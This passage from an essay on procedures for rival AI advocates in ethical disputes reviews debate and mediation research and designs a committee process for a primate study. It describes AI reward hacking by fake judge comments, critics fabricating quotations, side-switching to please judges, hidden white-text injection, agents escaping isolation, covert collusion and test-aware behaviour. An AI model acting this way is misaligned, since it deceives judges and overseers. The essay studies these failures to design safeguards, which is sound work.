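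Steging and colleagues used only one fairly small model, and each question contained all the facts. Neither advocate had private evidence that the other could expose, so the experiment did not test one of the strongest reasons for having opposed parties. It suggests that making copies of a model argue doesn't add much when they all have the same file, whereas the company and the labour department would know different things.

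### Training AI systems to win

The models in these experiments had no extra training in how to win arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a training method in which an AI judge scores a model's answers. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of improving the answers.

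The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the comparison condition, the model submitted a solution, and its reward rose with the number of the judge's eight votes that marked the solution correct. The model soon learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

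In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones throughout training, and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training.

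The AI critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also learned to win unfairly. In early trials, they wrote such long critiques that the judge almost always sided with them, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Even then, debate produced better solutions than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

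Kenton and colleagues also found that rewards mattered more than instructions. They told some critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. But critics got more reward when the judge rejected a solution, so these critics learned to nitpick just as much as those told to attack. Some solvers told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones, because right answers convinced the judge more easily.

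These results support the premise that an institution's structure can matter more than its advocates' character. They also mean that a duty of candour would need to affect the reward an agent receives in training, since training that rewards winning may override an instruction to be honest.

Human judges also have weaknesses that an advocate could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a style designed to mislead: being long-winded, using jargon, using fallacies or repeatedly returning to its opening facts. On average, these styles shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No single style had a significant effect by itself.

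The debaters used these tactics because Liu and colleagues had instructed them to. The researchers also discarded manipulated debates that failed to sway any of six AI judges, so less carefully chosen manipulation might have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained the debaters against human judges or tailored their arguments to individuals, and a system trained that way might be more persuasive.

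Only 30% of participants who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. These comparisons don't show that spotting the manipulation or looking for physical evidence caused the better verdicts, since more careful readers may do both.

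Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side arguing for the true culprit spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. But they used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier to solve.

AI advocates may soon have more influence over judges than human lawyers do. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Two equally skilled AI advocates might cancel out each other's influence, but a side with a weaker advocate, or none, would be at a greater disadvantage against an AI than against a human lawyer.

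### Moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions without agreed answers. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They asked four models for their views five times, then again in different words, and discarded every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording. This left 145 questions.

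Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with a model, then let the model choose its side. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might learn that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. Models often switched to the side this judge seemed likely to favour. They rarely abandoned their own view when the researchers didn't describe the judge.

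Switching sides makes sense for a system whose goal is to win, but it would be a serious fault in an agent representing one side of an ethical dispute. The company needs its agent to argue that everyone should take the same test, even in front of an arbiter who dislikes tests. Assigning the agent a side prevents it from switching openly, but it could still drop the parts of the company's view that the arbiter seemed least likely to accept, and the company might not notice.

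When the researchers assigned the sides, models won more often when arguing for the view they had given beforehand. The judge's own opinions could explain this, even if conviction doesn't make an AI advocate more effective. The AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a question in about 84% of cases, whichever model argued for it. If the debaters shared many of its opinions, as models with similar training may, they would win more often on their own side because the judge already agreed.

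Another result counts against the idea that conviction improved the arguments. A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which side each argument's author had favoured. It generally judged the arguments that models wrote against their own views to be clearer and more relevant.

The judge also favoured whichever debater spoke second in each round, because that debater could answer its opponent's latest argument. The researchers could remove this advantage by having both sides write at the same time, but differences in ability were harder to remove. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates. Each model argued both sides of every question, so o3 did not win by getting easier positions. In a real dispute, a company that could afford the best model might win because it had the stronger advocate, much as some Philadelphia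 defendants got shorter sentences because they had better lawyers.

Carro and colleagues could measure who won but not whether the judge was right. To calculate accuracy, researchers compare each verdict with a known correct answer. They have such answers for questions about masks or supersonic aircraft, but nobody has an agreed list for moral dilemmas. If researchers used majority opinion instead, a judge would score well by agreeing with the majority even when it was wrong. If they used one moral theory, they would already have settled what the two sides were arguing about. So when a judge appears to have been persuaded, the change could equally be an improvement or a mistake.

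Researchers can still examine how a discussion changes when the moral views represented in it change. In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), Hazem Zohny introduced ADEPT, a system in which a language model plays several characters who debate an ethical question and vote. He had two panels of six characters debate how to allocate scarce ventilators. Four characters were the same on both panels. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist on one panel, and a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser on the other.

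Both panels chose a lottery weighted by clinical need and rejected taking ventilators away from patients already using them, but they reached this result by different arguments. The Kantian and the legal adviser drew attention to legal risk, public trust and the moral burden on staff, and all four continuing characters changed their final positions. Two debates can't show how often this happens, and the agreement between the panels isn't evidence that the lottery was right, because one model played every character. But the debates do illustrate how much power the person choosing the advocates has.

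In a larger exercise, Ricaud and Galushko (2026, *Can AI agents make law?*) had AI characters write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and several others. Half the experimental conditions added a "Hegemon" to oppose the rest. The constitutions shared a core of provisions, including protection against arbitrary termination and a guaranteed minimum of computing power. Apart from the Hegemon, almost no character voted against these provisions.

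This agreement may reflect the models more than the debate, because each model had its own preferences whichever characters it played. One devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, and another only 12%. The failures Ricaud and Galushko list for their method also include sycophancy and "persona collapse," in which a model stops keeping to its assigned character. If that happens to the appointed opponent, the others may appear to have answered its objections when it has only stopped making them.

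The assemblies also tended not to write provisions about humans unless the instructions mentioned them. No character represented humans, although rules for AI agents could affect them. Courts can also overlook affected people who have no advocate, as with the railway workers in Fuller's example. A more persuasive libertarian or idealist would not have solved this problem, because each advocate argues only for its own side.

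### The Habermas Machine

A neutral AI system can look for a statement that people who disagree can all support, instead of picking a winner. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that does this and described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that fair discussion could produce legitimate agreement.

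Members of a small group each write down their views on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions as if they were votes and presents the statements that rank highest. Members criticise the leading statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set of statements.

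More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. When the system competed with a participant acting as mediator, people preferred its statement 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements included the minority's objections while still respecting the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

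Winning 56% of comparisons is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The results also measure support for a statement, not whether it is true or just. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief could endorse a statement that repeats it. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, they suggest that AI mediation might let more people take part in careful discussion on equal terms, but say that much of the necessary research has yet to be done.

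Vague statements are another risk. The company and the labour department might both agree that "hiring should be fair and should give every applicant a real chance", but they would still have to decide whether the company can use its test. The system also tries to satisfy only the people in the group, so farmers and their customers could agree on a statement about pigs without anyone arguing for the pigs.

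In some disputes, the two sides have no common ground on the decision itself. The judges in the conjoined twins case had to allow the operation or forbid it, and no wording could have satisfied both the parents and the hospital. The Habermas Machine is better suited to disputes like the one over Mrs Timken's paintings, where each side can give up something it values less. Even in the hiring dispute, the machine might help the two sides agree on how much weight to give the test, which would leave less for an arbiter to decide.

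### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares two AI advocates for opposed ethical views with one neutral AI arbiter on the same disputes. Steging and colleagues compared a courtroom with a single model, but they used legal and logical questions with known answers. Tessler and colleagues compared a neutral AI with human mediators.

A direct test could use disputes like the one over hiring, between real people with something at stake, such as money or a rule they would have to follow. In some cases, each side would instruct its own AI agent, and the two agents would argue before an AI judge. In others, a single AI system would interview both sides, search the records and decide. The single system should get as much computing time as the two agents and the judge together. Otherwise, better decisions in the cases with two agents might only show that more computing time improves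 decisions.

The researchers still could not score the moral verdicts, but they could plant a damaging document in one side's records and score whether it came out. They could also give each side a plausible argument with a known flaw and check whether the decision relied on it. Afterwards, they could see whether the losers followed the ruling when they had a chance to ignore it.

Two variations would test the main arguments for rival advocates. In the first, researchers would vary whether the opponent has a clue to the hidden document. Based on the economists' and psychologists' evidence, advocates should do better when the opponent has a clue, and a neutral system might do as well or better when it can search all the records itself. In the second, researchers would secretly bias the judge in some cases and the neutral system in others. If Iossa and Palumbo are right about monitoring, losers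 with their own advocates should be more likely to discover the bias, an advantage that would not show up in an experiment with only honest arbiters.

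## What an institution for rival AI advocates would need

Suppose a team of neuroscientists wants to test a gene therapy for Parkinson's disease on 30 macaques. They would give the monkeys a toxin that causes similar symptoms, treat them, watch how they move for two years, and then kill them to examine their brains. A national research-ethics committee has to decide whether to allow the study. A patients' association supports the study because its members are losing the ability to walk and speak, and it thinks harming some animals to prevent that is acceptable. An animal-protection society thinks using monkeys this way is wrong, however many patients would benefit.

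Each group has an AI agent that searches for evidence, drafts arguments and sends messages. The patients' agent also controls a €400,000 grant that the association has promised the researchers. The society's agent can write to companies and public bodies on behalf of 50,000 supporters. Either agent could therefore affect the study without persuading the committee.

### A ruling that binds

The committee can settle the dispute only if its ruling binds both sides. In this example it does, because the law forbids the researchers to start without a permit. If the committee could only give advice, the losing side would have little reason to stop.

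The committee also has a legal standard to apply. The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments, for example, requires authorities to assess whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, taking ethical considerations into account. A committee that follows the directive must decide for itself how much suffering a treatment is worth, but it can't accept that monkeys don't matter or that no benefit could ever justify using them. The society therefore can't win with its main argument unless it first persuades legislators to change the law.

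Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, see an advantage in this kind of standard because people who can't agree on whether an act is moral often still have a formal process for deciding whether it is lawful. They survey ways of designing AI systems around legal rules, reasoning and institutions, and they call this legal alignment a "lower bound" rather than a complete solution. That seems right for the primate study, which could be lawful and still be wrong.

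Both agents also have to wait for the committee's decision, because forcing an outcome themselves would make the hearing pointless. For example, the patients' agent could pay the grant early, so that the researchers buy the monkeys and then argue that stopping would be wasteful. The society's agent could send the animal supplier so many complaints that the supplier cancels the order.

A rule against self-help works only if both sides obey it, so it is safer to remove their means of breaking it as well. The association could move the grant into an account from which only the committee can release it, and the society could suspend its agent's access to supporters' names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents get their principal's explicit approval before any irreversible or high-value transaction. That would stop an agent acting alone, but not one whose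 principal approved the transaction.

### Filing

Each agent first has to show whom it represents and what it may agree to. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions about deals between AI agents: who is behind an action, on whose behalf, on what terms, and with what authority. The association runs private hearings that companies use instead of courts, but the committee needs the same answers. If the society's agent offers to accept a study of ten monkeys and the society then disowns the offer, the time spent negotiating is wasted.

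Agents often can't prove this now. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that an agent usually presents its user's login details, so others can't tell it apart from the user. The brief recommends that agents carry short-lived credentials for a single task, which show who the user is, which company runs the agent, and what the user has authorised.

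The committee also has to limit how much each side can file. The society's agent could write 4,000 objections overnight. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take one committee member 1,000 hours, and the committee might miss the few that mattered. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests a remedy for a similar problem in science, where AI agents can write papers faster than anyone can review them. The people or organisations running the agents would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers.

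Credits would work badly in the primate case, because neither side could fairly review the other's filings. A limit of, say, 20 pages per side would be better, with more allowed only if the committee agrees. The limit works only if the committee knows who is behind each agent, because otherwise the society could file through forty agents under different names.

Some of those affected have no agent of their own. The society speaks for the monkeys, but it also has donors and a wider campaign to think about, and might accept this study in exchange for better cages at another laboratory. No one represents the technicians who would look after the animals and then kill them, patients who would refuse a treatment developed on monkeys, or people who might join the first human trial and want to know that the therapy has been properly tested. The committee's staff should list such groups and appoint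 advocates for those whose interests neither side will press. Otherwise, the two agents could reach a bargain that harms those without an advocate.

### Disclosure

Each side has a document it would rather hide. The patients' association paid for a pilot study on six monkeys, two of which had seizures after the highest dose. The society commissioned a review of whether lab-grown human brain tissue could replace the monkeys. The reviewer concluded that the tissue could show whether the therapy reaches the right cells, but not whether it restores movement.

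Both agents therefore have to hand over relevant documents before the argument begins, including those that weaken their own case. Without that duty, the society might never hear about the seizures and the committee might approve the highest dose. The duty has to cover the principals too, since an agent can't disclose a report that its principal has kept from it. The committee also needs the power to search the laboratory's veterinary records, which neither group holds.

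The laboratory might object that its records name staff whom activists could threaten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a claim without revealing the details. For example, an agent can prove that a buyer has enough money without showing the balance. The laboratory could perhaps prove in a similar way that no monkey died in the pilot. But such a proof covers only the claim someone thought to request, so this one would leave out the seizures. Removing the names from the full records would be cruder but more useful.

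A neutral examiner could then turn the documents into a shared record. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes this role for AI systems that assess software. The examiner lists what is in the code and is not allowed to rate its quality, because a model that has already reached a verdict picks out facts that support it. In the primate case, the examiner would list the earlier experiments, the doses and what happened to each animal. Both advocates would have to cite entries from that list.

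The duty of candour is harder to enforce, because training an agent to win may override an instruction to be honest. The committee's staff could test each agent on practice cases in which its own side's files contain a damaging document, and admit only agents that disclose it. They could also punish a group for its agent's false statements, which would give groups a reason to choose honest agents.

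An agent may also be disloyal to its own side. Suppose the company that runs the patients' agent also sells services to the therapy's manufacturer. The manufacturer wants a large study that regulators will accept, while the patients prefer a smaller one that finishes sooner. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and run agents, rather than on the software, which is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages.

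Under their proposal, those companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not let it materially harm users by steering them towards the companies' interests. They would need the user's consent before using data the agent collects for anything beyond the user's task, and before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose these rules for consumer services, especially health care and finance. In a hearing, the duty of loyalty would need a limit, because loyalty to the patients might lead their agent to hide the pilot report.

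### Argument

The two sides also need comparable computing resources. If the patients' agent had a hundred times as much computing time as its opponent, it could write a thousand versions of its argument and try each on a model that imitates the committee. The committee would then hear the version that best exploited its weaknesses. One solution is to run both advocates on the same public computers with the same allowance of computing time. This would also make it easier to keep records of what they did and to block outside messages.

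Equal computing allowances wouldn't make the sides completely equal, since a rich group could still use other AI systems to prepare its instructions. Whoever ran the computers would also have power over the advocates, much as Philadelphia's judges had over the private lawyers they appointed. A separate body should run the computers, so that the committee can't cut an advocate's allowance for annoying it.

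If both advocates use the same model, they will be equally able but have the same blind spots. Suppose macaques soon recover from the toxin without treatment, but the model has learned that they don't. The society's agent could win by objecting that the study can't show whether the therapy worked, but it might not see this. An AI judge built on the same model could miss it too.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns of a "legal monoculture" if most agents that draft laws and judgments depend on a few models. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each reviewer's assessment before the reviewers see each other's.

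Using different models brings back the problem of unequal ability. Staff could check for it by running a trial argument twice, swapping the models' sides the second time. If test readers favour the same model both times, they are responding to the advocate more than the case. Models from different companies may also have learned the same error from the same texts, so a human expert should still check the facts the decision depends on.

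Finally, the advocates must not be able to overwhelm or manipulate the judge. Limiting the length of arguments helps, and so does requiring every factual claim to cite the shared record. Törnberg points out that documents can be used to manipulate the AI systems that evaluate them. For example, the society's review could contain an instruction in white text for any AI reader to recommend refusal. The staff should convert filings to plain text before an AI system reads them. They also shouldn't tell the parties which model the system uses, so that advocates can't easily practise on a copy, though a skilled advocate might still guess.

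### A human, an AI or a mixed panel

Human judges would give the decision the most authority, because the committee is weighing suffering against benefit on behalf of a whole society, and that society can question or replace its members. But people read slowly, and AI advocates may persuade them for bad reasons. An AI judge could read every document and hear far more cases, but it might share the advocates' mistakes, and people would have little reason to accept its moral judgement. Kolt also worries that people may not be able to understand the opinions of much more capable AI judges. The losing side would then have little chance of finding mistakes in a ruling.

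People have already tried a mixed arrangement in much simpler cases. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announces a system for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that this was the first AI tool a major arbitral institution had used to generate awards. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. People review its work, and nobody has to use it.

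Training a model on earlier awards suits construction disputes because the awards show how arbitrators apply contract law that both sides accept. A developer could also train a model on 1,500 decisions about primate studies, but it would learn how earlier committees weighed suffering against benefit, and the society thinks those committees weighed them wrongly.

For the primate study, the best choice is probably a panel of seven people, helped by AI systems that could check citations, find contradictions and answer questions about the record. The members should write down their provisional views before they see any AI recommendation. Otherwise they might just sign what the system wrote. In minor disputes, an AI judge could decide first, and people could hear appeals and check a random sample of the unappealed decisions.

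Neither side should choose or employ the members. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for AI agents, breaks this rule in its own illustration. An AI agent flags a €340,000 payment, and the lawyer for the company that should have received it complains. The three people who have 72 hours to decide include an employee of the company that received the complaint.

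### The ruling

The committee should decide the facts separately from the moral question. Törnberg proposes something similar for science, where reviewers would first ask whether the evidence supports a claim and only later how much attention it deserves. The committee might find that the highest dose probably caused the seizures and that brain tissue can't replace the monkeys in tests of movement. It would then ask whether the likely benefit justifies the harm. This makes it harder for a member who opposes primate research to decide that the study is also bad science.

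Suppose the committee votes five to two to allow a first stage with 12 monkeys at a lower dose. The researchers must stop if any animal has a seizure, and must get permission again before using the other 18. The majority explains that the therapy could help many people with a disabling disease, and that the first stage would show whether it works well enough to justify harming more animals. The minority writes that a small chance of success doesn't justify making any monkey ill for two years.

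The society needs these written reasons to tell whether its disagreement with the majority is factual or moral. If the majority thought the seizures were mild when the record shows they were severe, it made a factual mistake that an appeal can correct. If it understood how severe they were and still thought the study worthwhile, it made a moral judgement the society rejects.

Kolt and colleagues argue that giving reasons helps people oversee decisions they can't follow in real time, and shows respect for those affected. But reasons are less useful if they don't describe how the judge actually decided. In the payment illustration, the panel is meant to see why an AI agent flagged the payment, because secure hardware has recorded its reasoning. Such a record can prove that nobody altered the text afterwards, but not that the text describes what produced the decision. Kolt and colleagues warn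 that current methods of explaining AI outputs often fail to describe what produced them. Human judges can also hide their motives, but colleagues who disagree can question them before the vote.

### Appeal and obedience

The study has to wait while the society appeals, because nobody can undo the harm to a monkey. A delay of 21 days would matter little to the researchers in a two-year project. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends cancellation periods, named arbitrators and agreed standards of evidence for valuable deals between agents, but notes that such remedies work only at human speed. Agents that act on an ethical view in seconds, for instance by rejecting a job applicant, could do a lot of harm before anyone heard an appeal.

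The appeal panel needs different members from the committee and, if it uses AI assistance, different models. It can check whether the committee misread the record, ignored an argument or relied on evidence that one side never saw. It should be more reluctant to reconsider the weight the committee gave to the monkeys' suffering, since it has no better claim to know the right answer. One appeal should normally be enough, because with repeated appeals the richer party could delay the study until the other ran out of money.

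The committee should still be able to reopen the case when new evidence appears. Törnberg would treat a scientific publication as provisional and link later corrections to any work that relied on it. The committee could do the same with its factual findings. If monkeys at the lower dose also have seizures, it should review other permits based on the finding that this dose was safe. The EU directive already requires authorities to assess primate projects after they finish, which at least gives the next committee better evidence.

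Once the appeal fails, the society's agent has to stop trying to block the study. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that compares records from both parties to an interaction and can narrow or revoke an agent's authority. Revoking an agent's authority would also revoke any authority it had passed to other agents, and the person responsible would still be legally accountable. The software's speed would help, because a human court might take days to stop an agent that can send thousands of messages in an hour.

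But Kolt fears that AI could detect and punish every minor offence, leaving no room for civil disobedience or challenging an unjust law. The committee should therefore revoke only the powers an agent could use to defeat the ruling. The society must remain free to criticise the decision, organise a lawful protest and campaign for a ban on primate research. If it loses those freedoms along with the case, it has much less reason to accept the procedure.

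### What people have tried

Very little of this is in use, and none of the new proposals is designed for hearings between rival ethical views. Törnberg sets out seven principles for AI institutions, including contestable authority, independent criticism and human control of the purposes agents pursue. He applies several of these principles in MoltJournal, a journal he runs for AI research agents. He describes it as an illustration and reports no results from it yet.

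Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, doubt that training alone can keep agents within their instructions. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how people record and review evidence. Monitoring, rewards and penalties are meant to make obeying the rules the agent's best option.

Most of the practical work concerns commerce. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for attaching legal terms to deals between AI agents. Its backers say such deals typically lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear route to redress (The Paypers, *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*). In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) drafts technical rules for disputes between agents and rejects the assumption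 that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction shows that a party has kept its contract.

| Proposal | What it covers | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | AI institutions in general, with science as the main example | A journal, with no results reported |
| Pierucci and colleagues | Agents that break rules or collude | A companion paper applies it to pricing agents in a model market |
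| Kolt and colleagues | How AI systems can follow law and legal methods | A survey of research, not a single system |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Companies' loyalty to people who use their agents | Nothing yet, since it needs legislation |
| American Arbitration Association | Construction disputes on documents alone | An AI arbitrator available since November 2025 |
| Legal Context Protocol | Commercial deals between agents | A standard launched in June 2026 |
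| Stone | Commercial disputes between agents | A draft specification |

Legal alignment comes closest to the primate case because it addresses what to do when people disagree about morality, but it mostly replaces the moral question with a legal one. Törnberg suggests a good way to test the rules, which is to put matched groups of AI agents under different rules and compare the results. Researchers could use it to compare page limits or methods of appeal. But he points out that such experiments can show whether agents pursue the goals people set, not whether those goals are legitimate.

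### Whether the agents will stay inside the procedure

The steps above assume that the agents argue before the committee and don't act without its knowledge. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, coordinated with each other and acted outside their assigned task. The incident shows that a rule keeping agents apart may fail without anyone intending it to, although these agents were not advocates in a hearing.

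Whether an agent gains by cheating depends on how often cheating is detected. Suppose the society's agent cares only about stopping the study, and has a 40% chance of doing so by argument. If it secretly disrupts the laboratory's supplies and goes undetected, it has a 90% chance. The committee detects half of such attempts, and when it does, it reverses the disruption and rules against the society. Cheating then works 0.5 × 90% = 45% of the time, so the agent does better to cheat. If the committee detected 70% of attempts, cheating would work only 27% of the time, and the agent would do better to argue.

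This is the kind of change in incentives that Pierucci and colleagues want, but it stops working once the society has lost its final appeal. Its agent then has no chance of winning by argument, so even a 5% chance of getting its way through sabotage looks attractive. The committee can no longer deter the agent by threatening it with the loss of the case, so it would have to threaten something else, such as a fine for the society or a ban from future hearings.

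The agent may not care about those penalties, even if the society does. Kolt doubts that sanctions will reliably deter AI agents, whose motives may be very different from those of people or companies. He considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system don't just avoid punishment but treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. An agent with that attitude would obey the committee even if nobody was watching. Kolt calls building such an agent "a tall order", partly because agents often learn to satisfy a measurement without doing what it was meant to measure.

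The two advocates might also collude. If both have learned to seek good ratings from the committee's staff, each might leave out the evidence most awkward for the other in return for the same favour. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which agents hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, so the staff may not catch this by reading the filings. They could also give the same files to copies of each model that have had no contact with the opponent. If a copy raises the seizures and the original advocate didn't, someone should find out why.

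Tests of this kind can miss agents that recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The safest approach is therefore to limit what an agent can do even if it wants to cheat. An advocate needs access to the record and a way to submit arguments, but not the grant, the supporters' names or an open internet connection. These limits are much stricter than those courts place on lawyers, who can go home at night and use their phones. The need for them also weakens the idea that an institution can work whoever fills its roles, because they would be unnecessary for an agent people could trust.

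The principals can still cheat in the ordinary ways. For example, the society could use a second agent that never appears before the committee. Only a penalty on the society itself would address that.

### Conflicts with no forum

The primate study may be an unusually convenient example, because a committee already has the power to decide it. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent refuses to buy a drug because its maker experiments on primates, and the maker's agent responds by cancelling the hospital's discount on other drugs. The hospital and the drugmaker are in different countries, and no committee has authority over both. Most ethical conflicts between agents will probably lack a shared authority too.

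It is unclear whose law would apply. Kolt and colleagues list as possibilities the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, user or the people it affects are located. The agents can't sue, because they have no legal personality. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* counts more than twenty protocols that let agents find services, negotiate and pay, and says that none addresses what happens when a transaction goes wrong. The site promotes a standard meant to fill that gap, so its publishers have a reason to exaggerate it.

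The hospital and the drug maker could create a forum by naming an arbitrator in their contract. The contract could also list the ethical grounds that justify refusing an order, so that the arbitrator has a standard to apply. This is a good solution for organisations that deal with each other regularly. But the contract binds only its signatories, who don't include the patients who need the drug.

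Ordinary courts could also hear some of these disputes. Bridget McCormack, the president of the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman expect courts to apply doctrines that nobody designed for AI agents, with expensive and unpredictable results. The association summarises their paper in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 blog post, is more optimistic. It argues that nobody could design a complete framework from scratch, but that judges could gradually adapt agency law, the rules about people who act for others. Users would be legally responsible for their agents unless an agent wildly exceeded its instructions. A special venue could hear disputes, with appeals to the civil courts.

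Agency law would help if the hospital had never told its agent to consider animal testing. It is less useful if both agents did exactly what their owners wanted, because the dispute is then between the owners. Where no forum exists, the agents should refer the conflict to their owners and not retaliate in the meantime. Even this rule isn't neutral, since waiting favours whoever prefers things as they are. The objection is therefore largely correct, and the institution mainly suits universities, hospitals, regulators and other bodies that already have the authority to decide.

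### One neutral system instead

Another objection is that a single neutral AI system would be simpler. It could interview both groups, search the laboratory's records and write a report for the committee. Nobody would have to equalise the advocates' computing time, limit their filings or worry about them colluding.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* proposes replacing a single AI judge with a separate examiner, advocate, critic and judge. A single judge has to gather the facts, weigh them both favourably and critically, and reach a verdict all at once, and the judges tested in the paper consistently leaned towards the favourable view. Those tests concerned software, and an ethics report might lean the other way or not at all. One operator could also run all four roles inside a neutral system, so the paper supports dividing the work but doesn't show that the patients and the society need their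 own advocates.

Rival advocates would still be worth having for two reasons. A technician who saw the seizures might talk to the society but not to an official system that the laboratory could influence. And if the neutral system were biased towards medical research, its own critic might share that bias, while the society would have a strong reason to look for it.

The committee could get most of both advantages by starting with the neutral report and giving each side the right to challenge it through its own advocate. In a routine case, such as a small change to a study it had already approved, there might be no challenge and the committee could decide on the report alone. In the primate case, the society would probably challenge even a perfectly accurate report, because it disputes how much the monkeys' suffering counts, and searching the records couldn't settle that.
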